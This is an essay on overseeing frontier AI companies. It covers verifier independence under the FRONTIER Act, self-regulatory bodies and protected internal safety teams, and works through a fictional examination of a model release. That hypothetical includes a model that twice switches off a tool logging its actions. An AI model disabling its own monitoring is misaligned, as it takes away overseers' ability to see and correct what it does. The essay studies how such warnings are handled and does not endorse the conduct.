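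Verifiers also may not see culture as their job. A writer from Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, described verification as a "crash test of the products" in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. That article was about an earlier draft, and the FRONTIER Act requires a separate yearly audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework. The auditor must assess whether the senior people responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out, which is close to a question about culture.

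### Would developers choose lenient verifiers?

The main objection, raised by AI Frontiers, is that developers would choose and pay the organisations that judge them. A verifier would have only a handful of clients, so it would lose much of its income if one left. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many existing assessors are small and vulnerable to this dependence.

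Letting a company choose its verifier can make assessments more lenient, even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a company has serious weaknesses, and each verifier independently has a 20% chance of judging them acceptable. If a regulator assigns one verifier, the company's chance of passing is 20%. If the company can learn the views of five verifiers first and hire the most favourable, its chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The increase would be smaller if verifiers used similar methods or didn't share their views before being hired, but judgements about culture leave more room for disagreement than most technical tests do.

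Supporters of private governance reply that competition would work differently under a public standard. According to Fathom, its head, Andrew Freedman, wants competing verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. A verifier that kept quiet to please one client would therefore risk its whole business. Freedman and Hadfield add that a market for verification would build up the expertise that is now scarce outside the AI companies.

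The threat of losing a licence is a real deterrent, but catastrophes are too rare to reveal which verifiers are lenient. If a careful verifier's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lenient verifier's clients have a 2% chance, then after five years the careful verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one still has a 90% chance. The Commerce Department would therefore have to check verifiers' work before anything went wrong. The bill lets it order new assessments to validate earlier findings, but Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, objects that a government able to check verifiers' results would largely duplicate their work.

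Rechecking a random sample would limit the duplication. A simpler remedy, as with the Australian banks' independent reviewers, would be for the regulator to choose the verifier and charge the company. Supporters would still get the outside expertise they want. The bill already bars companies from tying the compliance auditor's pay to the result, but leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to later regulations. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the bill. It is less clear whether developers would still support it if they couldn't choose their verifier.

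Compulsory insurance, which AI Frontiers prefers, has limits too. Thomas notes that the entire pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, while the FRONTIER Act counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion.

### Self-regulation under supervision

American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules under the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, funded by industry fees. It can inspect, fine, suspend or permanently bar its members. The Cato Institute warns that a similar body for AI could decide whether a company may sell its models.

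In Thomas's design for an AI version, independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. A levy on computing providers would fund the body, so it would not depend on any one developer. Its examiners would audit companies' practices from data selection to monitoring after release. Companies could appeal its decisions to the government supervisor and then to a federal court.

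Thomas also suggests licensing the safety officers who approve a company's tests. This could help officers speak up, because one who refuses to sign could take the licence to another employer. However, the board would have only a dozen or so members, and most of the other companies that could hire the officer might sit on it too.

The small membership would also make confidential findings awkward to handle. A report on why one company's engineers fear their managers would help its rivals with recruiting and marketing. The body could restrict such reports to its independent board members and permanent staff, and keep employees on loan from other developers out of culture examinations.

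Google, its AI chief Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported versions of this model in the summer of 2026. The White House drafted an executive order to create such a body, but the order had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. At the end of September, the White House announced a pact that leaves enforcement to the companies and has no penalties, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) reports.

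### A protected team inside the company

An internal team could follow a decision as it happens, which outsiders rarely can, but it needs protection from the people it examines. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, gives the example of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group at the time. The chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board, they rotated every year, and nothing protected them from dismissal. Yet the board relied on this group for the information it needed to challenge the chief executive.

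Caputo proposes that the board approve appointments to the team, that members be protected from removal, and that the team have its own funds and report directly to the board. These changes would make it safer to deliver bad news, but only if the board were willing to defend the team. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, and within days he had returned and most of the board was set to leave. Caputo thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

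### A constructed examination of one release

The following example and its numbers are fictional. Like a Dutch bank examination, it has four stages: preparing, gathering evidence, reaching a judgement and following up with the board.

In a hypothetical case, a developer allows three weeks for final tests before it releases a model. On the ninth day, an evaluator reports that the model twice switched off a tool that recorded its actions, and asks for ten more days of testing. The company releases the model on schedule, and no harm follows. Two culture examiners and a technical specialist then study the decision. A release that caused no harm is a good case to examine because nobody can judge the warning with hindsight.

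**Preparing (two weeks).** The examiners collect the test schedule, release checklist, escalation log, minutes and messages between the people involved. They also ask for every draft of the risk summary, to see whether someone shortened the warning. For comparison, they read the same documents for an earlier release that caused no dispute.

**Gathering evidence (four weeks).** They interview 14 people separately, including the evaluator, the evaluator's manager, the heads of safety and product, the chief executive, two directors and a former employee. They ask about specific events: "When did you first hear about the logging problem?" "What did you think would happen if you asked for a delay?" "When did a release date last move, and who moved it?"

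The examiners can't observe the original meeting, so they attend the release meeting for the next model and two routine test reviews, which people are less likely to rehearse. They note who speaks first, whether anyone treats the release date as open to change, and what happens after someone objects.

They also survey the 300 people who worked on the release. Staff say how far they agree with statements such as:

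- I would ask for a delay if a test result worried me.
- People in my team soften bad results before passing them on.
- I know who can stop a release.
- When I last raised a concern, I found out what happened to it.

Unlike in APRA's survey for banks, agreement isn't always favourable: with the second statement, it is a bad sign.

**Reaching a judgement (two weeks).** The specialist checks how serious the logging problem was. Colleagues who took no part challenge the conclusions, and the company can correct factual errors. The evidence could support either of these findings:

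| | The warning got lost | The warning arrived, but nobody acted |
|---|---|---|
| **Records** | The release committee received one line about a "minor logging issue" | The committee received the full report two days before the decision |
| **Interviews** | Committee members say they would have waited if they had known | Several members had doubts, but each thought the date was fixed |
| **Observation** | Managers present the results, and no evaluators attend | The chief executive opens by asking whether everyone is ready to launch |
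| **Survey** | Most staff would ask for a delay, but few hear what happens to their concerns | Most staff know who can stop a release, but few would ask |

**Following up.** If the warning got lost, the company can fix the problem mostly by changing its formal procedures. Evaluators should send their full reports straight to the committee, which should record its answer. The company could make this change within two weeks, and the examiners could check it by tracing the next ten warnings.

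If nobody acted, the examiners would go through the decision with the committee and ask what would have made a delay possible, since better paperwork wouldn't help. The company might stop announcing release dates before testing ends, have the chief executive speak last, and let the head of safety order a ten-day delay without anyone's approval. The examiners would then watch the next two releases. If nothing changed, a government supervisor could seek an enforceable undertaking or limit the company's internal use of its next model, whereas a verifier could only report the failure to the government.

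This finding could be correct even if the logging problem turned out to be trivial. The committee released the model without knowing that.

### Where the examination could break

The examination takes eight weeks, not counting any follow-up, while the final tests take three. If the company releases a model every six weeks, another will be out before the examiners report. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining slow, periodic reviews of culture with quick reviews triggered by a release. In the last week of testing, two examiners could read the original test reports and ask five people whether anyone wanted more time. They would have a good chance of catching a lost warning while the company could still act on it, but would be less likely to discover that everyone had quietly given up on delaying the release.

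Owning company shares could also distort employees' answers. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if a critical report lowered the share price by 5%, so even someone unafraid to criticise the company would have a reason to answer favourably. Questions about dated events help because examiners can check the answers against records. The survey could also ask people to choose a broad band for the value of their shares, which would show whether those with more at stake gave better scores.

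Employees' fear of speaking openly is harder to deal with, and the FRONTIER Act could make it worse. The bill would make the developer and the verifier keep the materials supporting each report for at least five years, and let the Commerce Department and the attorney general see them on request. It allows personal details to be removed from the public version but doesn't clearly keep interview notes from the employer. An engineer who criticised a manager in an interview could reasonably worry that the manager would read the notes. The regulations would need to say that only the verifier may hold the notes, and limit when officials can see them. Even then, if five people attended a meeting, a quotation could identify the speaker, so examiners should report what several people described or what the records confirm.
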